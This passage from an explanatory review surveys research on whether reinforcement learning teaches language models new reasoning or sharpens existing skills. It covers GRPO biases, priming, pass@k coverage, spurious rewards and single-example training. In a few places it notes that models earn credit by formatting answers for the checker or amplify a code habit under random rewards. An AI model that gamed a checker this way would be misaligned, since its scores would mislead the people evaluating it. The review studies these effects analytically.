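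Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba. Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. They kept growing under ordinary GRPO after the rise in reward had slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers much shorter with no loss of accuracy. Only some of the growth in length therefore accompanies real improvement, and the rest is an artefact.

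The bias probably doesn't explain much of what happened in R1-Zero. DeepSeek's published formula for that run does not divide by length, although the code may have differed. The bias should also make wrong answers grow faster than right ones, but Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. They excluded responses that hit the length limit, which could hide some of the effect, but the bias still does not directly explain why correct answers grew eightfold.

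### Four habits and a number game

If reinforcement learning amplifies habits that are already present, a model without them should improve less. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two similarly sized base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps of PPO with identical settings. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

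The researchers tracked four behaviours:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama, and even more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while Llama hardly developed them.

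Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by first fine-tuning Llama on Countdown examples that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviours, a step they called priming. After the same reinforcement learning, primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the priming examples ended in wrong answers, but scored 30–35% when primed with empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length. The examples therefore helped by showing Llama how to work through a problem, not by supplying correct answers or extra length.

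When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two, which are presumably less useful in Countdown. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of reflective words would have shown a decline in checking, although the model was still searching.

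Gandhi and colleagues also traced the behaviours to pretraining. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, verification and backtracking were infrequent. They selected documents that contained the behaviours and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama did about as well as Qwen. A Llama given similarly rewritten documents that lacked the behaviours improved little.

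These experiments show that a small amount of text can determine whether reinforcement learning succeeds. They don't show that reinforcement learning can never produce the habits unaided, because Llama had only 250 steps with four rollouts per problem, whereas R1-Zero had 10,400 steps with 16. The experiments also used only one game and models more than 200 times smaller than DeepSeek's.

### What the base models had read

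DeepSeek's base model had seen plenty of written reasoning in pretraining. According to the *Nature* supplement, its pretraining text came entirely from web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text deliberately, but acknowledges that the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. It also says that the written reasoning in the pretraining data lets the base model generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picks out and improves the good ones. This is close to Gandhi and colleagues' explanation, and it weakens any claim that the reasoning came from the reward alone.

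The copied answers are unlikely to have included o1's long chains of thought, because the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before the o1 preview came out, and OpenAI never showed users the original chains. But the base model could still have learned a good deal from step-by-step answers written by earlier OpenAI models.

To control for copied reasoning, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. The trained model beat Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, scoring 18.1% to 4.6% on the latter. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's release, so its problems cannot have been in the base model's training data. A model can therefore improve a great deal without having been trained on the output of any reasoning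 model. The control does not rule out the influence of ordinary worked solutions, which are plentiful in a mathematics model's training data, and it measured accuracy rather than how often the model reflected.

DeepSeek blamed its early failures with small base models on their limited capacity, but the success of Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that pretraining data matters at least as much as size. Liu and colleagues found the same with Llama-3.2-3B. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on five mathematics tests only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical web text, the same reinforcement learning raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. After another round of pretraining, on questions joined to their answers, it raised the score from 0.1% to 20.7%. The last version had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest afterwards, so a base model's initial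 score can be a poor predictor of how well it will do after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the usual starting point for attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, were also pretrained on questions joined to answers.

### Whether written reflection does any work

A model might write "let me check" because successful text often contains the phrase, even if the check changes nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this in R1-Zero by taking problems on which it sometimes reflected, sampling 100 responses to each, and comparing those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) divides the responses of eight reasoning models at the point where the first candidate answer appears. Most of the reflection after that point confirmed the first answer, and the models reflected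 more after it on easy problems than on hard ones.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in R1. R1 typically states the goal, works through to a first solution, and then goes over the problem again several times. Early passes may try something new, but later ones often return to ideas it has already examined, which they call rumination. For each problem, they found a range of response lengths at which R1 was most accurate, and longer responses were much less accurate. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this drop, because the comparison is between responses to the same problem, but a response may be long because it had already gone wrong.

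*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) is the most sceptical study. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, collected over a million responses during training, and used GPT-4o to label those in which the model switched strategies. These shifts occurred in about 6% of responses and did not become more common with training. The smallest model was right in 2.6% of responses with a shift and 16.4% of those without one.

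That gap is misleading, because more than 80% of the shifts occurred in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%, and the difference shrinks to about 8 percentage points when responses to the same problem are compared. In crosswords, responses with a shift were right more often, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the clue. The models improved only slightly in training, with the smallest model rising from 31% to 35% in mathematics, so they are a weak test of what happened in R1-Zero.

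d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report the same pattern for R1 itself, with 20% accuracy after a shift and 54% otherwise. But DeepSeek measured R1 at 97.3% on the same 500 problems, so R1 was probably not reasoning at its usual length in their experiment. Their figures for how often it shifted also range from almost never to 5%.

A model may change strategy because its attempt is already failing, in which case low accuracy is weak evidence about whether changing course helps. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested this more directly by running their smallest model a second time on every problem, with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32% to 41%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Reconsidering can therefore help, even in a model that gains nothing from its spontaneous changes of strategy. The effect in crosswords was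 less than half a percentage point.

DeepSeek argues that long reasoning helps because a model can correct itself within a long chain of thought, whereas separate attempts cannot build on each other. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, while R1 scored 79.8% with one. R1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from self-correction. Some of it may come from more careful work before the first answer. That would also explain how R1 can write more on harder problems, as DeepSeek found, even though models reflect less on them, as *First Try Matters* found.

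Final accuracy may also be too coarse a measure. *AhaPro* (2026) uses picture-and-word puzzles to track how a model's candidate answers change as it reasons. It distinguishes finding a better candidate from adopting it, since a model can generate the right answer and then discard it.

### Changes inside the network

Researchers can also test whether reflection is more than a style of writing by looking at a model's internal activity. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that behaviours such as backtracking correspond to directions in the activations of models distilled from R1. Adding the backtracking direction while the model writes makes it backtrack more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. A fairly simple change to the activations can therefore control each behaviour, but these models were trained to imitate R1's outputs, so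 we cannot tell from this result what reinforcement learning adds.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared fine-tuning on worked reasoning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in a small Qwen model. They tracked attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Fine-tuning activated many new heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO activated few, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of pathways the model already has.

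Their evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is mixed. Switching off such heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Doing the same in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40% to 53.3%. The method also identifies heads by contrasting openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with more formal ones, so it may partly detect style.

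Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate old abilities from new ones in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's responses into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result, and looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would induce each type. The base model then wrote the text, while the reasoning model ran alongside it to determine when to use each type of step. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add to the base model's activations.

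For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, steering the base model with learned directions for different types of reasoning step closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models, with steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. For models fine-tuned on reasoning examples, it closed about 11%. Choosing the type of step at random cut the recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model worse than it was without steering. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while fine-tuning on reasoning examples teaches it new ones.

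The experiment has limits that favour this conclusion. The base model had considerable help, because the reasoning model supplied the decisions at every turn and the researchers used its outputs to find the directions. All four base models were from the Qwen2.5 family, which may have had unusually suitable pretraining. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than R1-Zero often used, and Venhoff and colleagues note that the poor recovery for imitation may reflect a weakness in their method. The larger models also recovered less of the improvement on harder problems. With steering, Qwen2.5-32B scored 95.5% on GSM8K, close to the trained model's 97.2%. On 500 problems from MATH, steering raised its score from 61% to 82%, but the trained model reached 96%, so better timing leaves about 40% of the improvement unexplained.

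## Do trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Researchers test this by sampling both models many times on each problem and comparing their pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, as k grows.

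*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, got wrong when it chose the most likely token at every step but got right after training. With random sampling, the untrained model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. GSM8K is easy, though, so these problems may never have been far beyond the base model's ability.

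### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) each with a version trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They added two trained models with strong AIME results, including the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO*. The Qwen models had 128 attempts per problem on most of the tests and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC. The base models got the same prompt as the trained ones, with no worked examples, which if anything put the base models at a disadvantage.

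The trained models were ahead on every test with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The two strong AIME models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming and in geometry problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already received some fine-tuning.

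Accuracy can rise while coverage falls if training makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the chance to 90% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two, pass@1 rises to 72% and pass@256 falls to 80%. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of shift on Minerva. Training increased the number of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved and the number it never solved, and reduced the number it solved 10% or 20% of the time.

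They concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already sample and teaches it no new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

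Their other evidence is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the base model's own more predictable responses. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model was already likely to write such responses. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so one unlikely step may barely change it. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the solution.

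### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of hitting the answer to a given problem. A real model's guesses are not uniform, but some of a base model's coverage on AIME could come from guessing.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the base model had a valid derivation for five of six (they left out a seventh as ambiguous) and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain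 most of the base model's rare successes, but the AIME sample is tiny.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@k, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If 20 of 200 samples have the right answer and only 2 of those also have correct reasoning, pass@100 is almost 100%, while CoT-Pass@100 is 75%.

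Wen and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@k to Qwen2.5-32B and the model trained from it in *DAPO*. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. With CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, because the base model soon found correct derivations as well. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has many physics problems and less restricted answer formats.

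There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 judge each one several times. They checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems and found it fairly reliable. The judge may still favour the trained model, because it had itself learned to write long, explicit reasoning and because derivations had to be complete as well as accurate. A base model could therefore lose credit for a sound idea if it skipped an obvious step. The measure also doesn't cast doubt on the programming results, because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

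Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning, although it rewards only answers. Let p_c be the probability that the model reasons correctly, α the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for incorrect reasoning. For large groups, the average advantage of a correctly reasoned rollout is

(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ,

and that of an incorrectly reasoned one is −p_c(α − β) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p_c = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.9 and −0.2. Training therefore reinforces correct reasoning on average whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues accept that this can fail when a base model has a bad habit that happens to give right answers.

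According to the theorem, training makes correct derivations more common if the model already produces some, which is compatible with sharpening. The lead at k = 1,024 doesn't rule sharpening out either. If a base model derives an answer correctly once in 10,000 attempts, its CoT-Pass@1024 on that problem is only about 10%. Wen and colleagues do establish that training improved the reasoning as well as the answers, and that ordinary pass@k on AIME makes base models look better than they are. The improvement was slow and incomplete. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

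### The invisible leash

There is also a theoretical reason to expect sharpening. In the idealised formula from the first section, training multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a probability of zero stays at zero. In its strict form, the argument is that training cannot take a model outside the support of its base model, which is the set of responses the base model gives a probability above zero.

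The strict form is true in that idealised case but rules out almost nothing. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every finite response a probability above zero. Even a very weak base model therefore has some chance of producing a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as it does any other text of that length.

The argument is stronger when it is about finite sampling, because a few dozen rollouts on a very hard problem will probably contain no success to reinforce. However, training on other problems can raise the model's chance of solving the hard one.

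Wu and colleagues therefore measure coverage, which they call empirical support, before and after training. They count how many problems training added to coverage and how many it removed.

Their main test case is Nvidia's ProRL, which trains models for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The 2025 paper that introduced it says in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and stayed within one subject. To keep the model exploring, ProRL loosens clipping, removes uninformative groups, applies a KL penalty and regularly resets the reference policy. Four of its developers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*.

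Wu and colleagues gave the models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 problems. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring task, the first version stayed ahead of the starting model no matter how many attempts both had.

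Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a hard set of graph-colouring problems, the first version was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and its starting model 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but within 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% of the problems and the starting model 40%. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 25 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts and the starting model 28.

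The evidence therefore supports ProRL's claim to widen coverage on some tasks, but the losses were three to four times as large as the gains. Losses also exceeded gains for the seven other trained models compared, though for some by only a few problems. The ProRL result is little evidence about exploration from scratch, because its starting model had already learned from R1 by distillation. Luck and checker mistakes can also produce rare successes, and they matter more at thousands of attempts.

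Keeping entropy high, as is usually advised, may not keep a model's answers varied. In the same measurements, ProRL's model became less certain about individual tokens during training, yet its final answers became more alike. A model can vary its wording a great deal and still reach the same answer by the same route. Wu and colleagues also measured how likely the models were to write solutions produced by R1 and by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On problems that neither the starting model nor the ProRL model solved, training made those solutions less likely, so it had moved the model further from approaches that work.

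### Problems that enter and leave coverage

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a net loss hides real gains, and that the losses come from training too long on problems the model can already solve.

Their explanation starts from the slope of the pass@k formula. Raising a problem's success probability p by a small amount raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that amount. With k = 256, this multiplier is 256 when p is zero and almost zero when p is 1/8. If a model gets one of eight rollouts right and p really is about 1/8, the problem's pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can improve reliability but cannot widen coverage, and it can concentrate the model on the few approaches it samples most.

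Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). After the fifth epoch, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on MATH problems outside the training set stayed at about 72%. On two harder tests, the remaining 15 epochs raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model got at least seven of eight rollouts right on 64% of the training problems, up from 16% at the start.

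Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in a run on olympiad problems. On test problems from the same collection, the first 150 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

Chen and colleagues then tracked individual problems from three tests not used in training. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

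Some of this movement is noise. If a problem's true success rate is very low and never changes, a single success among the 512 attempts of two evaluations is as likely to fall in the first as in the second, so going from no successes to one is weak evidence of learning. Five successes would all fall in the later evaluation by chance only about 3% of the time. Just 3 of the 38 gains pass this test, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains, although Chen and colleagues stress that the model did acquire new abilities.

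Their experiments on the cause are more convincing. In one, they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group, so they gave every wrong answer a fixed penalty, which shifts probability from the sampled mistakes to other responses. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder tests. It tended to fall when they trained only on problems that the model already solved more often. Many of the "failed" problems were probably within the model's coverage already, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time still fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to solve problems it never could before.

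They also built a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. About 90% of the weight goes to problems solved in at most one of eight rollouts, and problems solved in four or more get none. The table compares the method with ordinary GRPO on two of the four tests.

| Model | MATH-500 pass@1 (%) | MATH-500 pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025 pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025 pass@256 (%) |
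|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Weighted method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

On the other two tests, the weighted method's pass@256 was equal to the base model's or 0.2 points above it. The only large gain over the base model was on AIME 2025, where ten points correspond to three problems, and each method had only one training run. The method mostly prevents the loss of coverage but slightly lowers pass@1. Learning from rewards therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, but there is little evidence here that the trained model solves problems the base model cannot.

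### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a much larger widening of coverage. They repeat a three-step process three times:

1. Sample the current model 256 times on each training problem to see which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Choose 20 to 43 problems near the edge of what it can do, have a teacher model write solutions to them, and fine-tune the model on those solutions.
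3. Train with GRPO on a range of problems that is hard but still produces some successes.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and 500 MATH problems by 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these. They left 350 unsolved, which implies that they failed on only 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

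The new solutions come from a teacher, so the process is not pure self-exploration. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that had only the fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much the reinforcement learning added. The teacher's instructions also included checking halfway through and looking at an alternative method, so the examples may have worked partly by encouraging useful habits, as the priming examples did for Llama in the Countdown experiments.

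The size of the gain is also doubtful, because some of the starting scores are implausibly low. Wen and colleagues relied on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to judge solutions to competition problems, but in the tests by Cai and colleagues, the same model scored 0% on the 2024 AIME and 15.2% on the MATH problems with one attempt before training. The test setup probably cut off its long responses or misread its answers, so training may have taught the model to avoid those failures instead of improving its reasoning. The paper also counts 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left unsolved before training, but its percentages imply 53.

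The effect of ordinary GRPO also varied widely between models. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the curriculum's result, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on the MATH problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average change was small even though some models gained or lost a lot, so results from one model family may not hold for another.

### Learning from a stronger model

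*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares reinforcement learning with distillation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, and the version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. *DAPO* later reached 50% with a better reinforcement learning method, still more than 20 points below the distilled version.

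The result shows that a network of this size could hold a much better policy than it had found through its own exploration. Exploration was the bottleneck, and R1's solutions got around it. Wen and colleagues suggest that reward alone could not take the 32-billion-parameter base model as far because the model too rarely reasoned correctly and too often reached right answers through bad reasoning.

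These single-attempt scores don't show whether distillation widened coverage. Yue and colleagues tested that with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried, whereas a version of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning did not. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning kept or widened coverage on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.1%). The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts.

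A student can therefore learn solutions that it would hardly ever have sampled. But distillation doesn't explain where those solutions came from. R1's base model was much larger than the student's and pretrained differently, and R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The student may learn facts and standard techniques from R1's solutions as well as ways of reasoning, and the comparison can't separate their effects. It does suggest that a large model could do the exploring and smaller ones could copy what it finds.

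### What pass@k can establish

The table lists the problem-by-problem counts. A gain is a problem only the trained model solved, and a loss is one only the starting model solved.

| Comparison | Problems | Attempts at each | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 | 30 | 1,024 | 0 | 4 |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL version 2 | 3,404 | 1,024–16,384 | 48 | 175 |
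| Wu and colleagues, OLMo-2 1B | 1,547 | 256 | 83 | 104 |
| Chen and colleagues, after 20 epochs | 976 | 256 | 38 | 152 |
| Cai and colleagues, with a teacher | 560 for each of five models | 256 | 226 | 38 |

Every comparison without a teacher shows a net loss of coverage. This is good evidence that the usual recipes trade coverage for reliability, but weaker evidence that they never produce anything new.

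If a base model solves a problem with valid reasoning, even once in 1,000 attempts, training did not create the ability to solve it, but a base model that fails every time may still have a success rate above zero. After 256 failures, the rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and after 8,192 it could be as high as 0.04%. A problem that enters coverage at 256 attempts after training may therefore be one that the base model already solved once in 100 tries, and making it reliable would count as sharpening. Of the studies here, only the one by Wu and colleagues took enough samples to rule this out for most of its problems.

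Pass@k also counts solved problems regardless of method. If a base model solves a problem by listing every case and the trained model finds a short proof, both count as solving it, and the score doesn't reflect the new proof. Pass@k can overstate what training added, too, because a trained model can be credited with solving a new problem just for putting its answer in the place the checker reads.

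Coverage at 1,024 attempts is of little use to someone who needs an answer unless they can tell which attempt is right. A programmer with a good set of tests can find a base model's one success in 1,000, but a student with an unfamiliar integral usually can't. Raising accuracy from 12% to 96%, as ProRL did on graph colouring, is a large practical gain even if coverage doesn't increase.

The choice of test problems also limits what these comparisons can show. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solves 96% of the 500 MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so training could add at most about 19 more. New abilities would be easier to detect on tasks where the starting model almost always fails and where researchers know what it was already trained on.

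## How much of the gain can be had with little or no real reward?

Researchers can also weaken the reward and measure how much of the improvement remains. A reward based on the right answer provides information about which attempts succeeded. If a model improves almost as much without that information, it probably had most of the skill already.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps of GRPO. Between runs, they changed only the rule for giving a rollout a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

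| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Gains from rewarding wrong answers are easier to explain than gains from random rewards. Many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound, and a rollout must also present its answer in a form the checker can read to earn the reward. Random rewards don't depend on the reasoning or the format.

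Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping. If rewards are random, every response has an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the updates would cancel out on average. Clipping upsets this balance by blocking updates that would further lower a token's probability once it has fallen by more than 20%, or further raise it once it has risen by more than 20%. An already likely token can fall that far but has no room to rise by 20%, so the average push on it is upwards, which favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance.

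Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 65% of the MATH-500 problems by writing a Python program and predicting its output, since it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of these problems right, and 28% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 95%. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points to 64.4%, without any training.

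The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no such habit to amplify, and random or wrong rewards mostly left their scores flat or lowered them. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code 92% of the time but did better without it, and nearly all its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code.

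Code use can't explain all of the gains, because rewarding wrong answers only when they contained no Python still gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the full gain on MATH-500. With correct rewards, the use of code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in prose, which suggests that real rewards taught it something more. The difference between correct and other rewards was also clearer on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

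### One training problem

The reward in *Spurious Rewards* contained no information about the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the reward correct but trained on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. With the best choice of problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

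One of the problems that worked well for training asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could usually do every step except the last, which is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The listed answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate, and the untrained model gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. This problem could hardly have taught the model the geometry and number theory on which it also improved.

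Accuracy on the single training problem levelled off within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising for over a thousand more steps. By the end, the model wrote multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working on the training problem, while its answers to test problems stayed readable.

A single problem still gives more feedback than it might seem, because each step had 1,024 rollouts and the reward could be used to distinguish careful attempts from careless ones. Two problems that almost never earned a reward gave much less improvement than the rest, so the reward did matter. But Wang and colleagues also gained 27.4 points on MATH-500 with no reward, using only the entropy term that makes a model's outputs more varied. They attribute much of the improvement from some problems, and a similarly large part of the improvement from the full set, to the model learning to present its answers properly.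 Single-problem training often failed when Shao and colleagues tried it on other model families, although Wang and colleagues had reported gains with a small Llama model.

### Sharpening without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the base model untouched and changed only how they sampled from it. Their target is the power distribution,

π_α(y | x) = π(y | x)^α / Σ_z π(z | x)^α,

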